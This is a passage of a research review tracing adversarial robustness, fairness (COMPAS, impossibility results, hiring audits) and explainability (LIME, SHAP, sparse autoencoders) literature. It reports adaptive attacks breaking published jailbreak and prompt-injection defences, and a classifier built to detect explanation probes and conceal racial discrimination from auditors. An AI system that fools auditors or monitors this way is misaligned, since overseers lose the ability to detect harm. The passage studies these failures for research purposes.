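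The older work also continues. Among the August 2026 papers on Waseda's list, the ones the classifier rates as most typical are largely about image recognition, malware and sensors. Papers on jailbreaks and prompt injection mostly get lower scores, as one would expect from a classifier trained on a decade of papers about small perturbations, so the list may undercount the newest branch.

### A harder problem with a clearer purpose

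Rando and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, think the move to language models has made progress less likely. They note that even the restricted image problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, and that the language-model problem has none of the features that made the image problem manageable.

A successful attack is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A picture of a cat labelled "dog" is plainly an error, but whether a long answer is harmful depends on the reader and the context. Many researchers now use another language model as the judge, which can make mistakes or be fooled by an attack itself. A defence that uses a filter similar to the judge may get an almost perfect score and still let through all the harmful answers that the judge fails to detect.

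The limit ε also has no counterpart in language models. An attacker may write anything, continue over many turns, or retrain a model whose parameters are public. Text consists of separate words, so a program can't search for attacks through small, continuous changes as it does with pixels. In early 2025 Rando and colleagues reported that skilled people still found better attacks than automated methods. This weakens adversarial training, which needs a fast search for the worst case at every step and without one can prepare a model only for attacks that developers already know.

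Finally, researchers can't easily repeat each other's tests. Companies update their models without notice and add filters that outsiders cannot inspect. A defence can also look safe because it makes the model refuse too much, so a fair test has to measure how useful the model remains across an open-ended range of tasks.

Later work partly supported this pessimism. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. Researchers had repeated the mistake from 2018, even though many in the field knew about it.

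Rando and colleagues also present arguments against their own view. The problem may look harder because researchers have moved from a toy version to the real one, as Gilmer and colleagues had asked. Preventing jailbreaks could be simpler in one respect than making image classifiers robust, since a model should never give instructions for making explosives, whereas a classifier must output "cat" for some images and not others. Newer models are also harder to attack than older ones, and companies can add filters and monitoring so that a single failure does less damage. Rando and colleagues grant that this protects users in ordinary circumstances, but they object that the average case has improved much more than the worst case, and the worst case matters more as models become capable of greater harm.

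The two sides differ partly over what counts as success. Making attacks ten times as expensive is a large improvement for a company that wants fewer harmful answers, but it may not be enough for someone worried about one determined attacker with a dangerous goal. Rando and colleagues suggest that papers should state whether they aim to demonstrate a real danger, where a loose definition of harm is acceptable, or to advance the science, which calls for small problems with exact rules.

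Some researchers are trying to bring such rules to the new systems. Tekeste and colleagues list certified robustness for language as a research gap, and some of the August 2026 papers on Waseda's list propose guarantees for multi-turn conversations with language models and for robots that act on what they see. Such guarantees still need a precise limit on what the attacker may do, and nobody has found an equivalent of ε for open-ended language.

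## Fairness: a steady share of a growing field

Adversarial robustness researchers lost their exact measure of success when they moved to language models, but fairness researchers had several almost from the start. Within months of the COMPAS dispute, they had proved that some of these measures conflict. The wave of research that followed has held a roughly steady share of conference papers and influenced several laws, but its effect on systems in use is harder to establish.

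### Two ways for a risk score to be fair

The data behind the dispute came from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores that defendants received in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica treated a score of 5 or more on the 10-point COMPAS scale as high-risk and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

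| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Rated high-risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low-risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated high-risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the two error rates in the third and fourth rows. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered with the last row, which shows that a high-risk rating meant roughly the same thing whichever group a defendant belonged to. Both sides had correct numbers but used different definitions of fairness.

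*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) stated the two definitions precisely. Northpointe's criterion is predictive parity, which requires the same proportion of people rated high-risk to reoffend in each group. ProPublica's is error rate balance, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate (the proportion of non-reoffenders rated high-risk) and the same false negative rate (the proportion of reoffenders rated low-risk).

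The two conflict when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, suppose a program rates 100 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high-risk | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high-risk and reoffend | 30 | 12 |
| Rated high-risk and do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Correct high-risk ratings | 30/40 = 75% | 12/16 = 75% |
| False negative rate | 20/50 = 40% | 8/20 = 40% |
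| False positive rate | 10/50 = 20% | 4/80 = 5% |

The program satisfies predictive parity and misses the same proportion of reoffenders in both groups. But people in group A who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be rated high-risk as those in group B. To equalise the false positive rates at 20%, the program would have to wrongly rate 16 people in group B as high-risk instead of 4. Only 12 of the 28 high-risk ratings in group B would then be correct, or 43%, compared with 75% in group A.

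Chouldechova derived the general rule from the definitions. If p is the base rate (the proportion of a group that reoffends), PPV the proportion of high-risk ratings that are correct, and FPR and FNR the false positive and false negative rates, then

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates (p), their false positive rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a program whose high-risk ratings are never wrong. With base rates of 51% and 39%, COMPAS could not have met both criteria, wherever Northpointe set the cut-off. Some critics thought ProPublica's cut-off was too low, but Chouldechova also found a large imbalance in error rates at a higher one. Around the same time, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for calibration, which requires every score, not just the high-risk label, to mean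 the same thing in each group.

The choice between the criteria therefore depends on what a wrong rating does to people. Chouldechova considered a simple hypothetical policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer penalty. Under this policy, the average penalties for two groups of non-reoffenders differ by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in the groups' false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added a year, ProPublica's figures would imply about two and a half months more on average for Black non-reoffenders than for white ones. A false positive does less damage where a high-risk rating brings help, such as extra support after release.

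The base rates may themselves be biased, because they measure new arrests rather than new offences. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's measured rate will be too high. A score can then satisfy predictive parity and still pass the bias in policing on to court decisions.

### A conference of its own

These results gave researchers a programme that was easy to join. They could propose a criterion, prove what it ruled out, and test a new training method on public data, including ProPublica's. They also soon had a place to publish, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which first met in 2018 and is now the Association for Computing Machinery's FAccT. At the first meeting, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that identify gender from photographs made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned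 men.

Unlike most venues in this field, FAccT invites work from law, the social sciences, the humanities and policy as well as from computer science and statistics (ACM FAccT, *List of accepted papers*). Silva and Oduro count 70 accepted papers in 2020 and 206 in 2025, with most of the growth between 2021 and 2022, when the number rose from 74 to 174. FAccT grew 2.9-fold over the whole period, as did the ten conferences in their corpus combined, so its share of the total stayed at about 1%.

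Fairness research also spread to fields with their own conferences. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) dates the first studies to use the term "software fairness" to around 2017 and finds that publications have risen markedly since then. Counts from machine-learning conferences leave out much of this work.

### Yearly counts and shares

The longest yearly series comes from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which searches for keywords in the papers of NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, FAccT and AIES, a smaller ethics conference. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives the counts of papers on fairness and bias up to 2024, and its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) adds the count for 2025. Dividing these counts by Silva and Oduro's totals for the same six conferences gives the approximate share of papers on fairness and bias.

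| Year | Fairness and bias papers | All papers at the six conferences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 57 | – | – |
| 2020 | 98 | 5,417 | 1.8% |
| 2021 | 150 | 6,253 | 2.4% |
| 2022 | 169 | 6,646 | 2.5% |
| 2023 | 212 | 8,580 | 2.5% |
| 2024 | 408 | 11,738 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 462 | 15,945 | 2.9% |

The number of fairness papers rose 4.7-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share was almost level from 2021 to 2023 and ended only slightly higher. In 2025, fairness papers increased by 13%, but their share fell because the six conferences grew by 36%.

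The jump in 2024 is somewhat suspect. That year, the share of papers that Stanford HAI classed as responsible AI, a category that includes fairness, fell from 13.8% to 9.0% at NeurIPS and rose from 3.4% to 8.2% at ICML. The two conferences draw on much the same researchers, so such large opposite swings suggest a problem with the keywords or the lists of papers. Stanford HAI describes this share at the general conferences as flat at around 8% since 2019, which can be true only of the long-run level.

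Silva and Oduro used a language model to read abstracts instead of searching for keywords, and found a similar share for fairness. They counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025. They put ethics papers at 5–7% of the total throughout, although their counts work out to 4.6% in 2020 and 6.0% in 2025. Fairness stayed near 40% of ethics papers. Over the six years it accounted for 1,778 papers, or 2.6% of those accepted at the ten conferences, while Stanford HAI's counts for the same years give 2.7% at its six conferences. Because the methods and some of the venues differ, the agreement is good evidence that the share is between 2% and 3%.

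About half of the 1,778 papers (883) deal with allocation, such as who gets a loan or a job. Another 690 are about how systems portray groups, for instance by repeating stereotypes, and 205 are about systems that work less well for some groups than for others. Fairness has a smaller share of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML than the overall figures suggest, because nearly half of the ethics papers there are about privacy.

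Ethics papers are also less common at the large conferences than the pooled share implies. At the seven machine-learning and language conferences, they made up 4.2% of papers in 2025, the year safety papers overtook them. Silva and Oduro's totals imply an average of about 4.1% there for 2020–2024, so if the share did fall, as they say, it must have fallen from a short-lived peak. The share of ethics papers that appeared at the three specialist ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–2022 to 32% in 2023–2025, so researchers did not shift toward their own venues.

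### A topic that seemed to collapse

Muntakim and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this stability. In SciTraj, their citation corpus, the number of papers on a topic they describe as fairness theory fell by 42% between 2019–2021 and 2022–2024, the second-steepest fall of their 30 topics.

The topic belongs to machine learning, for which SciTraj's sampling target at NeurIPS is the same every year, so the ratio is closer to a comparison of shares. NeurIPS accepted about 5,660 papers in 2019–2021 and 9,940 in 2022–2024. Scaling the ratio by that growth gives

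0.58 × (9,940 ÷ 5,660) ≈ 1.02.

The number of such papers at NeurIPS would then have stayed roughly level while their share fell by about two-fifths. This inference holds only if the samples for the two periods were about the same size and represented the conference well. SciTraj has fewer NeurIPS papers than its sampling target would allow, partly because NeurIPS was small in the early years, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

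This topic's share at NeurIPS fell by two-fifths, but the share for fairness overall may still have been steady. Muntakim and colleagues' software named the topic after a single paper, on training a classifier to make as few errors as possible while satisfying a fairness condition. That problem was typical of fairness research in the years after the COMPAS dispute, but the research now includes much else. The average topic in SciTraj also has more than 1,000 papers, so this one probably contains other learning theory, and some of the decline may be unrelated to fairness.

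Much of the growth in fairness research was in work on language models. Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026) sorted 692 papers on AI bias by hand in *Whose fairness?*. They attribute the surge after 2022 mainly to general fairness methods and to research on language, which accounts for 151 of the papers. The output of research on health systems stayed steady throughout.

Shrestha and colleagues' yearly totals, however, rose from 53 papers in 2021 to 145 in 2023 and then levelled off, with 154 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. If these figures were representative, fairness would have lost a lot of share since 2023, when Stanford HAI's count more than doubled. But they probably understate recent work, because Shrestha and colleagues found some of their papers by following citations, and new papers have had little time to be cited. They selected relevant papers from several databases, whereas the conference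 studies start from complete lists of what each venue accepted.

Gupta and colleagues counted 2, 3, 6, 6, 7 and 6 fairness papers in the six editions of the TrustNLP workshop, more consistent numbers than for any other theme. As the workshop grew, the share of fairness papers fell from 25% to 15%, though the counts are very small. Early papers measured bias for its own sake, in word lists or in Wikipedia text. By 2024, researchers were asking how much fairness reduces accuracy or increases computing time, and whether methods that make a model easier to explain also make it fairer, which they often did not. Gupta and colleagues conclude that fairness is changing from a goal in itself into one constraint among several.

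### Courts, hiring rules and standards

In July 2016, two months after ProPublica's article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing but required a written warning with them. The warning had to include, among other points, that studies had raised the question of whether such scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk. The court did not choose between definitions of fairness, and it let judges decide how much weight to give a score.

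New York City went further with a law on automated hiring tools, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often.

If a program passes 30% of men and 24% of women to the next round, the ratio for women is 0.8. This measure compares how often each group is selected, without accounting for how well the selected people later perform. It corresponds to a third criterion, statistical parity, under which every group has the same selection rate. Chouldechova thinks this criterion suits employment, where the law may call for it, but is hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The city therefore chose one definition for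 one purpose, and the impossibility results perhaps allow no more than that.

Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether employers comply. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported finding published audits for only 18 of the 391 employers whose websites they searched. The law leaves employers to judge whether their tools fall under it, so the missing audits do not prove that anyone broke it. The law also sets no minimum ratio, and an employer may publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

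The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) listed managing harmful bias as a characteristic of trustworthy AI in its voluntary 2023 risk framework. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey and Stanford HAI, 43% of organisations said the AI Act influenced their responsible-AI decisions, and 33% said the NIST framework did.

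The same survey suggests that formal rules and daily practice can move in opposite directions. The share of organisations that considered equity and fairness a relevant risk fell from 34% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, and the share working to reduce it fell from 29% to 22%. Over the same year, the share working on inaccurate output rose from 55% to 71%, and the share working on cybersecurity rose from 53% to 61%. The survey excluded China, and the mix of respondents may have changed between the two years.

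### American politics and funding

The United States has been the main centre of this research. According to Shrestha and colleagues, first authors there led 48.7% of the papers on AI bias and 58.3% of those on general fairness methods, which supply definitions and tests to the rest of the field. First authors in China led 17.2% of the papers on language models but only 1.3% of those on general methods. A loss of American funding would therefore affect general methods most, the area where China, the second-largest producer of papers, is least active.

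American policy turned against much of this work in 2025. In January President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had directed agencies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. In April the National Science Foundation, which had earlier run a programme on fairness in AI with Amazon, announced that it had ended grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Trump also ordered agencies that month to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to do so. Most statistical tests of fairness check for this kind of effect. In July the government's AI plan called for NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework. In December an order against state AI laws singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination for criticism. In 2026 Silva and Oduro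 described research associated with these themes as under attack.

Any effect of the grant cuts on publication would show up mainly in the proceedings of 2026 and later, because researchers had submitted their papers to four of the six 2025 conferences that Stanford HAI counts by the end of January 2025, before any of the cuts. Stanford HAI already reports that American responsible-AI papers at the six conferences halved from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese ones rose from 322 to 812. A change in how it assigns papers to countries may explain part of this reversal, since its previous edition gave 669 American papers and 268 Chinese ones for 2024. The counts cover privacy, security and explainability as well as fairness.

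### How close the research is to systems in use

Concern that fairness research was too abstract is nearly as old as FAccT. In 2019 Andrew Selbst and four colleagues argued at the conference that computer scientists tend to draw the boundary of the problem around the algorithm, although fairness is a property of the whole arrangement in which people use it. They described five traps. Researchers may

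- leave out the people and institutions that act on a system's output;
- move a method to a setting where it no longer fits;
- treat a formula as the full meaning of fairness;
- overlook how a new tool changes the behaviour of those around it;
- fail to ask whether the problem needs a technical solution at all.

COMPAS scores illustrate the first trap. Two counties could use COMPAS with the same error rates and still have very different outcomes if judges in one follow the scores and judges in the other override them, perhaps more often for some defendants than for others. A study that compares only scores and arrests would find no difference between the counties.

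FAccT's members have also examined whether the research reaches practice. In 2022 Benjamin Laufer and colleagues coded the papers from the conference's first four years, analysed their citations and surveyed community members to look for gaps between the research and its wider effect. That year Abeba Birhane and colleagues reviewed papers from FAccT and AIES and judged their treatment of marginalised groups well-intentioned but shallow.

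Silva and Oduro cover a much larger set, including 4,226 ethics papers. Of these, 78% mention harm to people or social groups in the abstract, but only 4.8% draw on evidence from deployed systems, 4.9% on audits and 9.8% on data from participants, while 68.5% use automated metrics. Only 252 of the ethics papers, or 6%, are mainly or substantially about race, the issue the wave began with. The four machine-learning conferences published just 30 of the 254 papers on race, a total that includes two safety papers. The figures are probably somewhat low, because Silva and Oduro read only titles and abstracts.

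Those who see fairness as a success can reply that a few studies of real systems may matter more than hundreds of benchmarks. After Buolamwini and Gebru published their results, the three companies they had tested released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019, two companies outside the first audit still had error rates above 20% for this group, which suggests that public testing had helped. Also in 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that a widely used health-care program referred too few Black patients for extra help because it predicted costs instead of illness. Their study appeared in *Science*, so counts of conference papers don't include it.

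On this view, we would expect a subject that has become an institution to hold a steady share. FAccT trains people who can carry out audits, and laws create work for some of them. A field that supplies standards and checks does not have to grow faster than the rest of machine learning to be useful, just as accountancy can matter to companies without taking up a rising share of business research.

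The argument is persuasive for hiring, credit and health care, where a system makes similar decisions about many people and an auditor can compare the results. It is weaker for general-purpose language models. The two criteria from the COMPAS dispute need a yes-or-no prediction and an outcome to check it against, and an open-ended conversation has neither. Researchers have built other tests, such as BBQ, a set of questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. But Stanford HAI found that the developers of seven leading models nearly always published results on general ability and seldom on BBQ or other responsible-AI tests. Developers may run such tests privately, but outsiders would still be unable to compare the models.

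The evidence does not show that the field was ever in closer contact with deployed systems, as critics imply when they say it lost contact. Silva and Oduro pool their figures on deployed systems over six years, so the figures cannot show a decline within that period, and the reviews of 2022 had already found that the early papers had too little contact with such systems. Most of the field worked on definitions, benchmarks and training methods from the beginning, while the best-known studies of real systems came from a news organisation and a few research groups.

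## Explainability: spread into other disciplines and a second wave in mechanistic interpretability

Critics of COMPAS also complained that its maker kept the formula secret, so defendants could not find out how the program had arrived at their scores. Deep neural networks pose a similar problem even when their developers publish everything, because people can't work out why a network gave a particular answer by reading its several million parameters. The methods that researchers devised for this problem in 2016 and 2017 have since spread into medicine, engineering and finance, while many machine-learning researchers have moved on to studying what happens inside the network.

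### How an attribution method divides a prediction

DARPA's programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid about a dozen teams to build systems that users could understand. The teams had to test their explanations on people. Much of the wider research, though, developed around a few methods that anyone could download.

LIME explains a classifier's prediction without examining the classifier's internal workings. It changes the input many times, for example by covering parts of a picture, and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results for inputs close to the original, and the weights in that formula serve as the explanation. In an early test, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using wolf photographs with snow in the background. Of 27 students who saw its predictions, 10 trusted it before LIME showed them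 that it relied on the snow, and 3 did afterward.

Saliency maps mark the pixels that most influenced an image classifier. The simplest version uses the gradient, which many adversarial attacks also follow.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide a joint profit among partners, and SHAP divides a prediction among inputs in the same way. Suppose a model predicts the risk of a heart attack from two facts about a patient:

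| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 2% | 4% |
| Smokes | 6% | 14% |

A patient with both risk factors scores 14%, which is 12 points above a patient with neither. If we add smoking first, it contributes 4 points and high blood pressure contributes the remaining 8. If we add blood pressure first, it contributes only 2 points and smoking contributes 10. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives smoking (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7 points and blood pressure (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5. With n inputs, the value for input i is

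φᵢ = the average, over all n! orders, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs that come before i and v(S) is the prediction when the model has only those inputs. Ten inputs already have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs sample some of them or use shortcuts for particular types of model.

The values always add up to the difference being explained, but they depend on the starting point. If the starting point is a smoker with normal blood pressure, the same patient's smoking contributes nothing and blood pressure contributes 8 points. The values also describe the model rather than the patient's body, so it does not follow that giving up smoking would lower this patient's real risk by 7 points.

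### Spread beyond computer science

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) collected 5,199 papers published up to the end of 2022. Most were still in computer science, but papers in medicine grew exponentially, and growth outside computer science was fastest in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The collection favours computer science, so the real spread may have been wider. Medical papers cited explainability research in computer science far more often than the reverse, which suggests that doctors and medical engineers were mostly applying methods from elsewhere. The LIME and SHAP papers were the two most cited within computer science.

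Growth continued after 2022. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found 934 publications for 2022, 1,274 for 2023 and 1,963 for 2024. The longest series that runs into 2025 comes from Matos, Lousã and Morais (2025), in *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI*. They found 8,099 papers, including 939 in 2022, 995 in 2023, 1,530 in 2024 and 3,367 in 2025. Their search also required a word such as "security" or "privacy", so these figures don't cover all explainability research.

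The doubling in 2025 also calls for some caution. The published search string does not restrict the words to titles or abstracts, so a medical paper that mentions patient privacy in passing could match, and nobody checked the results by hand for relevance. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, report a peak in 2023–2024 and a drop in 2025, which they attribute to missing records. Their selection of papers may also have contributed, because a sample weighted towards highly cited work will contain few new papers. They started from exactly 3,000 records, which looks like a download limit, and kept 1,521, with an average of 123 citations each.

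The measured size of the explainability literature depends heavily on how the field is defined. In searches of the Scopus database, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers, while *Multiplex coupling* (2026), a study of how research fields are structured, found 3,629.

| Source | Database | What the search required | Papers | Years |
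|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi | Semantic Scholar | Two keywords in title or abstract, plus papers from reading lists and citations | 5,199 | To 2022 |
| Suh and colleagues | Scopus | "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" beside "AI" or "machine learning", in title or abstract | 18,254 | About a decade |
| *Multiplex coupling* | Scopus | "Explainable AI" or a variant in the title; journal articles only | 3,629 | 2017–2025 |
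| Matos and colleagues | The Lens | An explainability term and a security or privacy term | 8,099 | 2010–2025 |
| Shrinivasa and colleagues | OpenAlex | An explainability term in title, abstract or keywords | 1,521 | 2016–2025 |

Since 2022, more machine-learning papers have used the word "explainable" than "interpretable", according to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026).

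Much of the recent growth probably comes from applications. In Matos and colleagues' corpus, *Scientific Reports* (606) and *Sensors* (359) have the most papers, and several medical journals are in the top ten. The title search in *Multiplex coupling* found groups of papers on brain tumours, chest X-rays, plant diseases, satellite images and financial fraud. These groups share a vocabulary but mostly cite different earlier work, as we would expect if researchers in each discipline were applying the same few methods to their own data. The evidence is much stronger for medicine than for finance.

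### No clear plateau at the core conferences

Explainability could have spread in this way while declining in machine learning itself. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used Google's Gemini to find explainability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2023 and 2024. They counted 617, about 4% of all papers there by Khanbayov and Kurban's totals. For 2025 they found 108 among 1,978 ACL papers (5.5%) and 79 among 2,871 CVPR papers (2.8%). These figures show how large the topic was, but not whether it was growing or shrinking.

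The growth of one keyword suggests that a topic can take off again after it has been around for years. Khanbayov and Kurban report that the yearly number of papers labelled "interpretability" rose 4.4-fold from 2022 to its peak in 2023–2025. The five conferences together grew 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025, so the label's share at least roughly doubled. Khanbayov and Kurban's early-warning rule missed this surge because it flags only recently introduced terms, and "interpretability" was already established.

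The methods used in explainability research have changed. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample, 31% of papers dealt with concept-based explanations, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, and 19% with mechanistic interpretability. Feature attribution and saliency maps together made up 18%. Practice seems to lag behind research, since 24 of the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey had used feature attribution in a recent project. The survey is small, but it fits the pattern in the bibliometric studies, in which users outside the core conferences still rely on methods from 2016 and 2017.

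### Explanations that barely depended on the model

Problems with those methods had appeared early. A saliency map that outlines a bird looks convincing, but the outline could come from the picture alone. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues, including the adversarial-robustness researchers Goodfellow and Gilmer, proposed two tests for this problem.

In the first test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. The network could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its decisions should have changed a great deal. In the second, they trained the same kind of network on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training pictures but learns nothing about what a bird looks like, so its maps should differ from those of one trained on the correct labels.

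Several popular methods failed the tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants barely changed and resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. Plain gradient maps did change. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods passed both tests completely. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) presents the tests as a necessary condition that even a very simple method should meet. Passing them doesn't make an explanation correct, since a map could change with the model and still mark the wrong pixels.

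*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected to the tests themselves. When a picture contains a single object, any sensible map will show that object, so maps from a trained and a random network may look alike because of the picture rather than the method. The study therefore used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation then passed. Comparing maps is also difficult, because *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that some numerical scores distinguished maps that looked almost identical. These replies weaken the case against particular methods, but users still have no way to check a map for an ordinary photograph, because nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

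LIME and SHAP have a different weakness, which is that a model can be built to fool them. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues used the COMPAS data to build a classifier that based its predictions for real defendants on race. Both methods feed the model altered inputs that often look unlike any real case. The classifier detected such inputs and switched to a harmless rule for them, so the explanations often pointed to an irrelevant feature instead of race. LIME was easier to fool than SHAP. An auditor who has only the explanations could therefore clear a system designed to discriminate.

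### How often researchers test explanations on people

Even an accurate explanation is of little use to a doctor who misunderstands it. Suh and colleagues found that 128 of their 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, had tested explanations on people. They first searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", which left 253 papers. Of these, 16 were off topic, and three readers scored each of the other 237.

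The true proportion is almost certainly higher. The search left out the words "study" and "participants", so it missed papers that used the common phrase "user study", and it could not find tests described only in a paper's body. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers in health care alone, so a total of 128 for all disciplines is hard to believe. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the conference papers they examined, and Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, about one in five of which had tested explanations on users. Suh and colleagues argued that even a tenfold error would raise their figure only to 7%. The proportion at the core conferences is higher than that, but most papers there still have no such test.

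Some of the tests were also weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether an explanation was explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

One reply is that many explanations don't need an audience. An engineer who uses a saliency map to find a bug can confirm the bug directly, and a scientist who uses an explanation to form a hypothesis can test the hypothesis in the laboratory. Suh and colleagues accept this but think such cases are a small minority. Another reply is that researchers should first check whether an explanation matches what the model does, which 56% of papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample claimed to test. People can't judge whether an explanation is accurate by reading it, and they may well prefer a false one that is easy to follow.

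In a 2021 user study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether or not it was right. This undercuts the original safety argument that a doctor who sees the system's reasons will know when to overrule it. It also suggests that explanations shouldn't be judged only by whether users like them. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly, but the same percentage said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality.

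Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers invent methods before deciding what the methods are for. They found new methods in 77% of papers and a formal definition of the goal in only 11%. One objection is that deep learning also advanced through trial and error, with theory following later. They answer that deep-learning researchers could at least see accuracy improve on shared tests, whereas explainability has no comparable measure of progress. Cynthia Rudin, a member of the group, went further in 2019, arguing that important decisions should use models simple enough to understand directly. Such models work well for many tables of medical or financial data, but nobody knows how to build a large language model that people can understand directly.

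### Looking inside the network

A SHAP value shows how a model's output depends on its inputs, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the steps in between. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the programme in 2020 using image classifiers. They identified features, such as a curve detector, and circuits, which are groups of connected features that carry out a task. Much of the early work appeared on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the later friction between the people who wrote it and researchers who had long studied language models, who accused them of rediscovering existing methods.

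A major obstacle is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It takes the vector x of a network's internal activity at one point and computes

f = ReLU(Wx + b), then x̂ = Vf + c,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f can have many times as many entries as x. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

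The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of x, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero. Researchers then examine the texts that strongly activate an entry and guess what it represents. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found an entry in the Claude 3 Sonnet model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they increased its value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers. A saliency map offers no comparable way to test an interpretation by intervening in the model.

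Conference papers with the label have multiplied, according to Khanbayov and Kurban.

| Year | Papers labelled "mechanistic interpretability" | Share of papers at the five conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13 | 0.11% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0.19% |
| 2025 | 100 | 0.51% |

Part of this rise may come from researchers adopting the term. Moshkovitz and colleagues' 19% amounts to about 117 papers at only three of these conferences in 2023 and 2024, nearly three times the 40 that carry the label at all five. Their count relies on a language model's reading of the papers, and they checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88%. But the gap is large enough to suggest that keywords missed much of the early work. Bibliographic databases miss even more. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 3, 9 and 23 publications in Web of Science for 2022, 2023 and 2024, partly because it doesn't cover blogs and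 forums and partly because many researchers use the methods without using the term.

The TrustNLP workshop offers a small but longer record of both waves. Gupta and colleagues counted 5, 4, 2, 3 and 2 explainability papers in the editions from 2021 to 2025, then 13 in 2026, although their text gives 11 at one point. Explainability's share fell from 5 of 8 papers in 2021 to 2 of 28 in 2023, then recovered to 13 of 41 in 2026. They attribute the recovery to mechanistic interpretability.

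### Why one topic can be both rising and level

Khanbayov and Kurban expect mechanistic interpretability to reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. That would require growth of 73% to 124% a year from the 2025 figure, which is well below the most recent growth rate. Du and colleagues, by contrast, place the topic on a "stable Plateau" in Paper Espresso.

The first figure is a yearly count of accepted papers, while the second result is based on a monthly share of labels in a feed of preprints popular with Hugging Face users. That feed more than tripled in size between May 2023 and October 2025, so a topic whose share stayed constant would have had more than three times as many papers by the end.

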